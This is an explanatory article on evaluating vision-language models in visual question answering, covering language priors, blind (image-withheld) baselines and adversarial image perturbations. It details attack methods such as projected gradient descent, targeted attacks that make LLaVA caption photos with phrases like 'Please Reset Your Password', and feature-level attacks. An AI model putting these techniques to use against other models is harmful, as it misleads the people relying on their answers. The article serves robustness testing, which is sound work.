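# How visual question answering holds up when the image is perturbed, and when models answer from language priors

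## Visual question answering, language priors and adversarial images

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image, usually in one or two words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the open-ended form of the task and built a large dataset for it. One of the uses they had in mind was helping visually impaired people. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text, now do VQA as one task among many. Researchers also use it to test whether these models' answers depend on the picture.

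Two things complicate that test. The wording of a question often suggests the likely answer, so a model can score well while making little use of the image. Someone who wants the model to fail can also change its answer by altering the image so slightly that it looks almost the same to a person.

An imaginary photograph of a ripe banana in a bowl on a kitchen table illustrates both problems. Agrawal and colleagues discuss the question "What color is the banana?" For this photograph, the right answer is "yellow".

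### Scoring an answer

People do not always agree about what a picture shows. Agrawal and colleagues therefore collected ten answers to every question, each from a different person, and scored a model's answer by how many of the ten had given the same one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Here n is the number of people whose answer matches the model's. If seven people wrote "yellow" for the banana, two wrote "yellow and brown" and one wrote "brown", a model that answers "yellow" gets full credit, min(7/3, 1) = 1. "Yellow and brown" gets 2/3, "brown" gets 1/3, and "gold" gets 0. The model's accuracy on a dataset is its average score over all the questions.

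An answer must match at least four of the ten people's answers to earn full credit, although the usual summary says three. To keep machine scores comparable with human ones, Agrawal and colleagues apply the formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine people and average the results. With exactly three matches, three of those groups leave out a matching person and give 2/3, while the other seven give 1, so the average is 0.9.

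The scoring procedure lowercases the answers, turns numbers into digits, and strips punctuation and articles, then requires an exact match. "Yellowish" scores zero unless one of the ten people wrote it. A more awkward flaw, which *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, points out, is that "yes" and "no" can both earn the top score on the same question. If six people say yes and four say no, a model gets full credit for either answer. Altering the image could then flip the model's answer without changing its accuracy.

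### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Most current vision-language models connect a vision encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA, a 2023 research model, with making this layout standard, after which the InternVL and Qwen-VL model families adopted it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA-1.5 is a useful example because Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) build their comparison of encoders on it in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*.

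The vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their accompanying text. CLIP takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It outputs one vector per patch, or 576 in total. Information passes between the patches during encoding, so the vector for a patch of yellow skin can also reflect the curved outline around it.

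The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of its own, an embedding. The projector converts the patch vectors into vectors of the same length as those embeddings. In the original LLaVA, the subject of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix W:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad \text{with } Z_v = g(X_v)$$

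X_v is the image, g is the vision encoder, Z_v holds the patch vectors and H_v holds the "visual tokens". Liu and colleagues found that a small two-layer neural network did better than the matrix, and LLaVA-1.5 uses one instead. Newer models keep this scheme and add to it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one visual token, and extra connections that carry features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

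The last part, the language model, writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains of the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL that the patch vectors simply enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. For the banana, LLaVA-1.5's context holds the visual tokens, the question, and an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase. From all of this the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of them. If the answer needs more tokens, the model adds the new one to the context and repeats the step. At step t the probability is

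$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, p)$$

where x is the image, p is the text of the prompt and y_{<t} is whatever part of the answer the model has already written.

The image is one input to this probability, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matters much. Training does not guarantee it either, because the training loss (the error that training reduces) counts only text tokens. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, saw a consequence of this in models trained without a vision encoder. At layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on visual tokens was only 0.217 early in training, then rose to 0.645 over a short stretch in which the loss fell sharply. They hypothesize that the visual tokens carried little usable information at first, so the model learned from the text and made little use of them. A pretrained encoder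 avoids this slow start, but the result suggests that a language model can get some way into its training on the text alone.

As those experiments imply, not every model uses the three-part layout. Some recent models drop the encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight to the language model, and it is unclear how much this hurts performance. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that encoder-free models will catch up at around 10²² floating-point operations of training compute, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model used. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, went up to 2.9 × 10²² operations and still found encoder-free models behind on VQA benchmarks. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since Chen and colleagues predict loss while Brown and colleagues score answers, and the model designs differ. The choice of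 design matters for robustness because a developer can swap in a robust encoder only if the model has an encoder.

### Language priors

Given the question without the photograph, most people would still guess "yellow", and a model trained on enough text or question-answer pairs would probably do the same. A language prior is the tendency to give the answer that the question's wording makes likely, whatever the image shows. The model relies on P(A | Q), the probability distribution of answers given the question, when the task requires P(A | Q, I), the distribution given both the question and the image.

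Some priors come from the world, where most bananas are yellow, and others come from the way people build datasets. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that in the original VQA dataset "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". The question writers could see the image, so they asked, for example, whether there was a clock tower when there was one. A system that answers "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without processing the rest of the question or the image, is right 87% of the time.

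A language prior can be reasonable. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, give the example of expecting "blue" as the answer to "What color is the sky?" But a model should revise that expectation when the image contradicts it. A model that answers "blue" for a photograph of a grey sky has failed to do so, and a benchmark full of blue skies will not reveal the failure.

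Goyal and colleagues tried to repair the benchmark. For each question they showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image has to give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The pairs turned out to be revealing about models that did receive the image, too. One model of the time, after training on the original dataset, gave identical answers for both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs. (In about 9% of cases the new picture ended up with the same majority answer as the old one, so a small part of that figure is legitimate.)

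The resulting dataset, VQA v2, is more balanced, but the workers could not always find a picture that changed the answer. For example, there was often no picture to choose from in which the banana was not yellow. Over the whole dataset, they gave up on 22% of the questions, some because the object was too small and some because the alternative was too rare. The prior therefore survives in VQA v2 for questions whose answer hardly ever varies.

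### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes in order to make a model fail. In the VQA setting the attacker changes the pixels and leaves the question alone. Malik and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, p,\, y)$$

where x is the original image, δ the change, p the question and y the correct answer. The loss 𝓛 is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For the banana, then, the attacker wants the change that makes "yellow" as improbable as possible. This is an untargeted attack. A targeted one raises the probability of a particular wrong answer, such as "blue". In both cases the attacker typically works with full access to the model, and the algorithms that search for δ differ a good deal in strength.

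The condition under the "arg max" keeps the perturbation within a budget, ε. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change to any single value in the image. Digital images usually store a pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most 4 steps up or down, about 1.6% of the full range. If a pixel on the banana has the values (230, 200, 60), the attacker can set red anywhere from 226 to 234, green from 196 to 204 and blue from 56 to 64. These changes are far too small to turn a yellow banana green. But the ℓ∞ norm doesn't limit how many values change, and a 336 by 336 image has 338,688 of them. The attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one, so that many tiny changes add up inside the encoder.

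This coordination distinguishes an attack from noise. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to ordinary images, LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder performed almost as well as before. When they attacked the same model with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy on a sample from VQA v2 fell from 75.46% to 28.40%.

A standard encoder, usually CLIP, is trained only on ordinary images. A robust encoder is also trained on adversarially perturbed images, so that its output changes little when an attacker alters the image within the perturbation budget.

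### What a correct answer under attack can mean

Suppose an attacker perturbs the banana photograph and the model still answers "yellow". The encoder may have preserved the colour in the visual tokens, and the model may have answered from them. Or the perturbation may have corrupted the visual tokens, and the model may have given the answer that the question alone makes likely. The accuracy formula gives a score of 1 in both cases.

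Averaging over many questions does not remove the ambiguity. Malik and colleagues tested robust encoders including FARE, a version of CLIP further trained on adversarial images. With FARE, LLaVA scored 67.10% on clean images and 40.94% under the 4/255 attack, compared with 28.40% under the same attack with the standard encoder. Much of that gain may come from better vision. However, a model that Goyal and colleagues gave only the question scored 44.26% on VQA v2. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the question-only model was trained specifically for this dataset and was evaluated on a standard test set, whereas Malik and colleagues ran LLaVA on 500 sampled images. Still, a system with no image can score about 40%, so LLaVA's score does not show on its own that its answers came from the image.

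Subtracting a model's blind accuracy (its score without the image) from its accuracy under attack does not isolate the contribution of vision. An attack supplies misleading visual tokens instead of just withholding the image, and it works against the correct answer whether that answer came from the image or from the language prior. This is probably why the standard encoder's score could fall so far below that of a question-only model. Some correct answers presumably survived because the prior was too strong for the attack to overcome, but accuracy alone is not enough to determine how many.

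Asking the same question about a photograph of an unripe, green banana in the bowl would be more informative, because the image and the prior would then point to different answers. If the model answers "green" both before and after the attack, the image almost certainly contributed, because the wording alone favours "yellow". If the answer changes from "green" to "yellow", the model has probably fallen back on the prior. If it changes to "purple", the prior does not explain the change, and the attack has more likely introduced false visual evidence. Photographs like this are rare, as Goyal and colleagues' workers found. For the many ordinary yellow bananas, a correct answer under attack could come from either the image or the prior.

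## Measuring what a model answers without the image

To interpret a model's correct answer of "yellow" on an attacked image, the evaluator needs the model's blind answer, its answer to the same question with the image withheld. If the blind answer is also "yellow", the correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the image. The image probably contributed if the blind answer is different, such as "brown".

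Doing the blind run before the attack saves compute. The blind run takes one answer per question and shows which questions are worth attacking, while an attack needs many passes through the model for every image. An evaluator who fixes the blind baseline in advance also can't later pick whichever version makes the result look best.

### How much the image can add

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express the value of the image through the training loss. The lowest average loss that any model can reach with the question and the image is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about answer A once question Q and image V are known. Without the image, the lowest reachable loss is H(A | Q). Ahmed and colleagues call the gap between these two losses β(D), where D is the dataset:

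$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

It measures how much the picture adds to what the question already reveals about the answer.

Suppose a dataset contains ten banana photographs, each paired with the question "What color is the banana?", and each photograph determines its answer. If nine bananas are yellow and one is green, the image adds an average of H(A | Q) ≈ 0.47 bits of information about the answer. A model that always answers "yellow" scores 90%, so training on this set does little to reward using the image. If five are yellow and five are green, the image adds one full bit, and the best score without it is 50%.

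Nobody can compute β(D) exactly for a real dataset. Blind accuracy is only a rough stand-in, because it also depends on how much the model knows, and it varies widely across domains. Ahmed and colleagues assembled questions from ten domains, from chest radiographs to scene text, and found that the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain. A blind score averaged over all ten would not describe any one of them.

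### Four ways to withhold an image

The evaluator can send the question alone or with a black image, a heavily blurred image, or a photograph from another question, but these methods are not interchangeable.

With LLaVA-1.5, sending only the question removes all 576 visual tokens from the language model's context. The other three options keep 576 tokens but change their content. A model that has almost always received visual tokens before a question may behave oddly without them, and some models don't answer at all. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) got empty replies from Molmo-7B-D on every text-only question and had to give it a plain grey image instead.

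Replacing the image with a black one keeps the usual input format, but the model can still answer questions about the black image. If it is asked whether there is a banana and answers "no", it is right about the image it was given. A heavily blurred banana is still a yellow smear, which is enough to answer a question about its colour. An unrelated photograph supplies real evidence about the wrong scene, and that evidence sometimes fits the question. If the original shows a banana in a kitchen, for example, a photograph of another kitchen may also contain one.

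Evidence from outside VQA also shows that it matters whether the image is blanked or removed. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose an action from a picture of a road. When a grey rectangle replaced the picture, the small model SmolVLM chose the same action as it had with the original on 90.3% of frames. With no image at all, it did so on 9.7%. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the model ignores the picture (grey rectangle) or that it relies on the picture almost completely (no image).

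Other models in the same experiment behaved differently. Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its original action on 39.6% of frames whether the image was replaced with a blank one, replaced with random noise or removed. MiniCPM-V-4.5 never kept its action under those three conditions, but kept it on 98.6% of frames when it received a frame from another scene. A test therefore needs several conditions to show which pattern a new model follows. It also needs to run the original image twice, because Kimi K3 gave a different action on 79.2% of frames when the same image was repeated. Without that repeat, its instability would look like sensitivity to the image.

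In a question-answering setting, Ahmed and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded as if the image supported the question when it didn't. The rate was 73.9% with a black image, 37.5% with a wrong image from the same domain and 23.7% with one from another domain. The true rates are probably lower, because the automatic judge flagged too many responses compared with human labels. The rates also measure whether the model went along with the question, not whether its answer was correct. It is still surprising that the black image had the highest rate, since it would seem to be the easiest problem to notice.

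### What "no image" and "black" mean in *Seeing without Looking*

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, under conditions they call "no image", "black" and "blur". The benchmarks were POPE, which has yes/no questions about whether an object is present; A-OKVQA, which has questions that need outside knowledge; and MME, which covers a range of perception and reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell sharply without the image but held up surprisingly well with a black or blurred one.

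The condition names are misleading. Some models require an image, so Lan and colleagues used an all-black image for the "no image" condition. Their "black" condition blackens the top half of the picture, or the top half and the bottom-left quarter. Their "blur" condition mixes the picture with random noise, at 50% or 75% strength. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models.

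| What the model received | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 94–98% | 77–90% | 79–92% |
| Entirely black image ("no image") | 50–57% | 38–51% | 50–56% |
| Half blackened | 85–89% | 69–79% | 71–86% |
| Three quarters blackened | 76–81% | 64–72% | 66–81% |
| 50% noise | 78–93% | 69–78% | 74–85% |
| 75% noise | 54–75% | 64–73% | 71–81% |

The simplest explanation for the gap is that part of the photograph is still there. If the top half of the kitchen is black, the bowl may still be visible in the bottom half. So the gap does not show that a black image gives models more information than no image.

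Context probably accounts for some of the rest. When Lan and colleagues blackened only the pixels of the object named in the question, the models still answered that it was present in 67–94% of the POPE cases, compared with 93–99% for the untouched images. The surrounding scene and the black silhouette were often enough to produce that answer. A language prior may also contribute, but it would depend on the scene. For example, a visible dining table may make a model more likely to answer that there is a chair. The question's wording alone can't explain the result, because accuracy on POPE fell to around 50% when the wording was the same but the image was entirely black.

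Images also contain redundant information. Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. As they acknowledge, the encoder has already mixed information between patches before the tokens are deleted, so the remaining tokens may carry information about parts of the image whose tokens were removed.

Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is insensitive to the loss of fine visual detail, and their results support this. But accuracy on the partly blackened and noisy images does not measure how well a model answers without the image. Only accuracy on the entirely black image comes close, and it still has to be interpreted with care.

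Lan and colleagues describe the results with the black image as near chance, but this seems wrong for A-OKVQA. The benchmark's standard multiple-choice form has four options, so if they used it, guessing would score about 25%, well below the models' 38–51%. The models must be getting some information from the question and the options.

The models weren't guessing on POPE, although their 50% score matches chance. When the test also allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5 and two of the Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to every question about the black image. The correct answer was "yes" for 149 of the 300 questions in the sample, so always answering "no" scores 50%. The models may have answered "no" because they are biased towards it or because they correctly read the picture as empty, and the score would be the same either way.

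How often models chose "unknown" also depended on the replacement image. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it when the image was entirely black, but they chose it 78% and 81% of the time when the image was 75% noise, even though a quarter of the original signal remained. An evaluator who used only black images would therefore judge these models less cautious than one who used only noise.

### Keeping the prompt the same

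Telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess changes the measurement. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks without images, once with no comment and once with an instruction that acknowledged the missing image and asked for a guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 subject categories, lower in 5 and equal in 2.

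Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as though an image were present works in a different mode, using patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. They did not examine the model's internals, so this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the mechanism, the blind run should give no hint that anything is wrong, because a model under attack receives an image and an ordinary question with no such hint.

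The instruction about answer format must also stay the same. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, the share of unsuitable images it accepted rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. If the blind run omits the usual request for a single word or phrase, the model may respond that there is no image, which the scorer will mark as wrong, and blind accuracy will be too low. It therefore helps to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

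*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish vision-language benchmark, follows this practice by removing the image and keeping the prompt and scoring rules unchanged. It also includes the reverse test, giving the model the image and any answer options but no question, to catch multiple-choice items whose options reveal the answer.

No single replacement is neutral, so it makes sense to use several. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) collects answers for a black image, a white image, random noise and a null input, all with the same text prompt, and takes the most common answer as the blind answer. For an evaluation under attack, it would be better to keep the individual answers as well. The majority vote returns "yellow" whether the model says "yellow" all four times or says "black", "white", "yellow" and "yellow", but the blind answer is less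 reliable in the second case because the model was partly describing the blank images.

Replacements that keep the visual tokens in place are probably a better baseline for comparison with an attack than text-only input, because an attacked image also fills those positions. Text-only accuracy is still worth reporting for models that accept input without an image, since it is the only condition with no visual input.

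### Datasets rebuilt to expose priors

Researchers have also changed the datasets so that a blind model, which is given only the question, scores badly. Goyal and colleagues made the first large attempt, balancing the data with pairs of similar pictures that give the same question different answers. Their blind model, trained on the original data, scored about 48% on the original validation questions and about 41% on the balanced ones, so balancing removed only a modest part of its accuracy.

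The question-only model that scored 44.26% on the VQA v2 test set did best on yes/no questions, scoring about 67%, compared with about 32% on questions with a number as the answer and 27% on everything else. Answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores about 61%, so the model does only about six points better than that. Part of that 61% is probably due to the scoring formula's leniency on disputed questions.

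Since this model learned from the dataset itself, its scores indicate how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. Running LLaVA without the image measures only what LLaVA answers. Either score can be higher, and a report should state which one it gives.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) took a different approach with VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors). They redistributed existing images, questions and answers between the training and test sets so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the two. In the first version, the most common answer to questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set, so a model that has learned to answer "tennis" to such questions loses points.

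The Stacked Attention Network, a standard model of the time that weights image regions by their relevance to the question, scored about 52% on VQA v2 and about 25% on VQA-CP. Both datasets draw on the same pool of questions and images, so most of the drop must come from the change in answer frequencies. VQA-CP is therefore a much harsher test of reliance on priors than VQA v2.

VQA-CP suits current models less well. The test only works if the model learned its priors from the VQA-CP training set and has never seen the test questions. LLaVA-1.5's training data include VQA v2, and the VQA-CP test set draws partly on the VQA v2 training questions, so LLaVA-1.5 has probably seen many of them with their answers. Its language model also has priors from ordinary text, which redistributing VQA questions can't change. And a low score on a shifted test set doesn't identify which individual answers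 came from the prior. Running a pretrained model without the image at least gives an answer to compare for every question.

### Blind tests of current models

Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This is an alarming figure, but it is a ratio of raw scores and includes what guessing would earn. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with them. That is 63% of its usual accuracy. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so random guessing would already give 25%. Subtracting the chance level c from both scores gives

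$$\frac{A_{\text{blind}} - c}{A_{\text{clean}} - c} = \frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} \approx 0.45$$

where A_blind and A_clean are blind and clean accuracy. So a little under half of GPT-5.1's accuracy above chance is available without the image. This is still a lot for a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

Their most extreme result came from a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored the frontier models that were given the X-rays and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The questions and options evidently contain patterns that a model can learn without any knowledge of radiology.

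As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 75.3% of the questions on MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), so a large part of the deletion may be due to chance rather than language priors. The deletion also leaves only questions that every model got wrong without the image. For an evaluation under attack, it seems better to keep all the questions and label each with the answer given without the image.

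The metric-estimation study by Meivar and colleagues applies a blind test to the task of estimating an object's height, width or depth in centimetres from a photograph. A single photograph from an unknown camera doesn't determine physical size, so the model has to combine visual evidence with information about the typical sizes of objects such as microwaves or chairs. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value. One part of the benchmark has 10,482 questions on nine everyday object categories. The other has 331 questions about 70 cluttered scenes, where the researchers measured the objects with a tape.

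On the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% from the question alone. The best two of the twelve open models that received the photographs, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each scored 30.8%, and a person who looked at the photographs scored 39.3%. On the larger part of the test, the same two Qwen models scored 38.9% and 43.6% respectively, higher than the 32.4% ChatGPT 5.5 scored without the photographs.

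In the first result, the lead over the best open models is only about 20 questions out of 331. If the two scores are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 13 points. The comparison is also between different models, so ChatGPT's better knowledge of object sizes may explain the lead. When Meivar and colleagues showed the open models a different object from the same scene instead of the one in question, accuracy fell clearly for eight of the twelve, by as much as 20.3 points. The models were using the image, but on this task a strong prior was more useful than the information they got from it.

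In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) report results at the opposite end of the scale. They collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and kept the original question for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions per image, three based on the original question or on simpler sub-questions and the fourth based on the image alone. Eleven models answered all five questions with the image, and six of the open models also answered without it.

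Blind accuracy was between 1% and 9%. On the original questions, the six models scored 5–9% without the image and 40–69% with it. The contrast with MMMU-Pro is probably due partly to the answer format, since a model is unlikely to guess a free-form answer about a chart or a document. The models are also smaller. Some may have declined to answer, which would lower the scores further, but the published accuracies don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

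All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone, scoring from 10.0% to 42.0%. Singla and colleagues take the decline from the original questions as a first sign that models had been relying on the wording. Their own blind test makes this doubtful. If the models get only 5–9% of the original questions right without the image, they have little accuracy from language priors to lose, and a drop such as Phi-4 Multimodal's from 49.8% to 10.0% must have another cause. The new questions are probably harder. An automatic rater put their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's reference answers to the new questions.

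### Choosing the questions

Blind accuracy ranges from under 10% to about half in these studies, and it depends on the dataset, the answer format and the model. The rule that follows is to state it for every dataset and every question type, next to the clean accuracy and the score of the best constant answer or random guess. The evaluator should also name the method of withholding the image. For results discussed above, such a record would look like this:

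| Questions and model | Image replaced by | Guess or constant | Blind | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B (Lan and colleagues) | Black image | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B (Lan and colleagues) | Black image | 25% if four options | 38% | 77% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 (Asadi and colleagues) | Nothing | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| Original questions, Qwen3.5-9B (Singla and colleagues) | Nothing | Not reported | 8.7% | 69.3% |

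Attacks are most informative on question types with a large gap between blind and clean accuracy, because most of the correct answers on them need the picture. Where the gap is small, even high accuracy under attack reveals little about vision. No published threshold defines a large enough gap, so it is safer to report the types separately than to drop some of them. The individual blind answers are also worth keeping, to check later whether a changed answer matches the language prior.

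VizWiz needs an extra check because the accepted answer to more than a quarter of its questions is "unanswerable". Blind people took the photographs to learn about their surroundings, and many of the images are blurred or miss the object. A model that always answers "unanswerable" gets all of those questions right, and so does a model that gives this answer because the image is missing. The prompt can make this answer more likely. When Liu and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to reply "Unanswerable" if it had too little information, its accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%.

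An attack can accidentally raise a model's score in the same way. If the perturbation makes a photograph unreadable and the model answers "unanswerable", it is marked correct on every question with that reference answer, so the damage can be mistaken for robustness. The evaluator should therefore count the "unanswerable" questions in the sample and report blind, clean and adversarial accuracy on the answerable ones separately.

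## Choosing an attack strong enough to test the model

After recording the blind answers, the evaluator can attack the images. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might have changed more answers. A high score can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. In the comparison by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with the standard CLIP encoder scores 26.34% on VQA v2 under one attack and 0% under a stronger one with the same budget of 8/255.

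### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The untargeted attack introduced earlier raises the loss on the correct answer y, which is the same loss that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, p, y) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, p)$$

If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 for the banana photograph, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If a perturbation cuts the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6.

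A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen wrong answer, y^tgt:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, p,\, y^{\text{tgt}})$$

Making a model give a particular answer is usually harder than making it give any wrong answer, so a successful targeted attack is strong evidence that the model is vulnerable. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLaVA caption photographs with unrelated sentences such as "Please Reset Your Password", using 10,000 steps per attack. With the standard encoder, they succeeded on all 25 photographs for each of three sentences, even with a budget of 2/255. A report that the same kind of model keeps a third of its VQA accuracy at the larger budget of 8/255 is therefore somewhat suspect.

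An untargeted attack is the usual choice for measuring VQA accuracy, since any wrong answer lowers the score. A targeted attack is still useful for questions the model answers correctly despite the untargeted one. On a yes/no question, for example, the evaluator can target the opposite answer.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for the perturbation. It repeats four steps:

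1. Compute the gradient. The attacker runs the model on the current image and works backwards through the language model, projector and encoder to find how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
2. Take a signed step. Each value moves by a fixed amount α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Project into the budget. Any value that is now more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value.
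4. Clip to the valid range. Any value below 0 or above the maximum returns to that limit, so that the result is still an image.

In one formula, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, this is

$$x_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_k,\, p,\, y))\big)\Big)$$

where x_k is the image after k rounds and Π_ε is the projection. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and y^tgt replaces y.

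The signed step follows from the ℓ∞ budget. A small step s changes the loss by about Σ gᵢsᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. If no value may move by more than α, this sum is largest when every value moves the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. A value with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient.

In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) run PGD for 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. If a red value on the banana starts at 230 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 232, 234, 236 and 238. The fifth step would take it to 240, but the projection returns it to 238. Clipping limits a value that starts at 252 to 255, although the budget alone would allow 260.

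The fixed step size is a weakness. If the steps are too large, the search jumps back and forth across a good solution, and if they are too small, it may run out of rounds before reaching one. The best size also differs between models, so using a single setting can make one model look more robust than another even when it isn't.

Croce and Hein published Auto-PGD (APGD) in 2020 to remove this choice. It starts with steps of twice the budget, carries part of each move into the next (momentum), and saves the image with the highest loss so far. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the saved image if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The user only has to choose the number of steps and the loss. APGD can still fail if the loss is a poor guide to the score or the gradients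 are inaccurate, and both problems can arise in VQA.

### Attacking the encoder or the whole model

The attacker has to run the language model, usually the largest part of the system, to compute the gradient of the answer's loss. An attack needs less computation if it skips the language model and instead perturbs the image so that its visual features differ as much as possible from those of the original.

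Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model with an alignment module called a Q-Former between its encoder and its language model. The Q-Former takes in the image features and the question, and outputs 32 vectors. Their feature attack maximizes the mean squared difference between these vectors for the clean image, q, and for the attacked image, q′:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QAVA}} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(q_{i,j} - q'_{i,j}\right)^2$$

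M is the number of vectors and N is their length. This attack needs no reference answer and used 6.3 GB of graphics memory, compared with 32.6 GB for the whole-model attack.

When the attacker knew all the test questions, the two methods did about equally well. The whole-model attack cut accuracy from 78.00% to 42.41%, and the feature attack cut it to 44.41%. When the attacker had to use 25 random questions, the whole-model attack cut accuracy only to 54.53%, while the feature attack cut it to 44.07%.

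However, a feature attack can change the vectors greatly without changing the answer. If the features that carry the banana's colour survive, or if the prior is strong enough to produce "yellow" without them, the model still answers correctly. A whole-model attack targets the answer itself, whether it comes from the image or the prior. A claim of robustness therefore needs a whole-model attack, although adding a feature attack takes little extra work.

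### Attacking one question or many

An attacker who posts a doctored photograph online may not know what people will ask about it. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on 32 images from VQA v2, with 50 questions for each. They perturbed each image once, then asked all 50 questions about it.

| Questions used to make the perturbation | Part attacked | Accuracy on all 50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
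| None (clean images) | None | 78.00% | None |
| One of the 50 | Whole model | 57.07% | 208 s |
| All 50 | Whole model | 42.41% | 7,788 s |
| 10 random, about other images | Alignment module | 44.85% | 387 s |

Damage from an attack on one question spreads only partly to the others. Attacking with ten random questions, usually unrelated to the picture, did almost as much harm as attacking with the 50 real ones and took about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why irrelevant questions work so well. The feature attack may damage the visual information in general, so that the particular question matters little.

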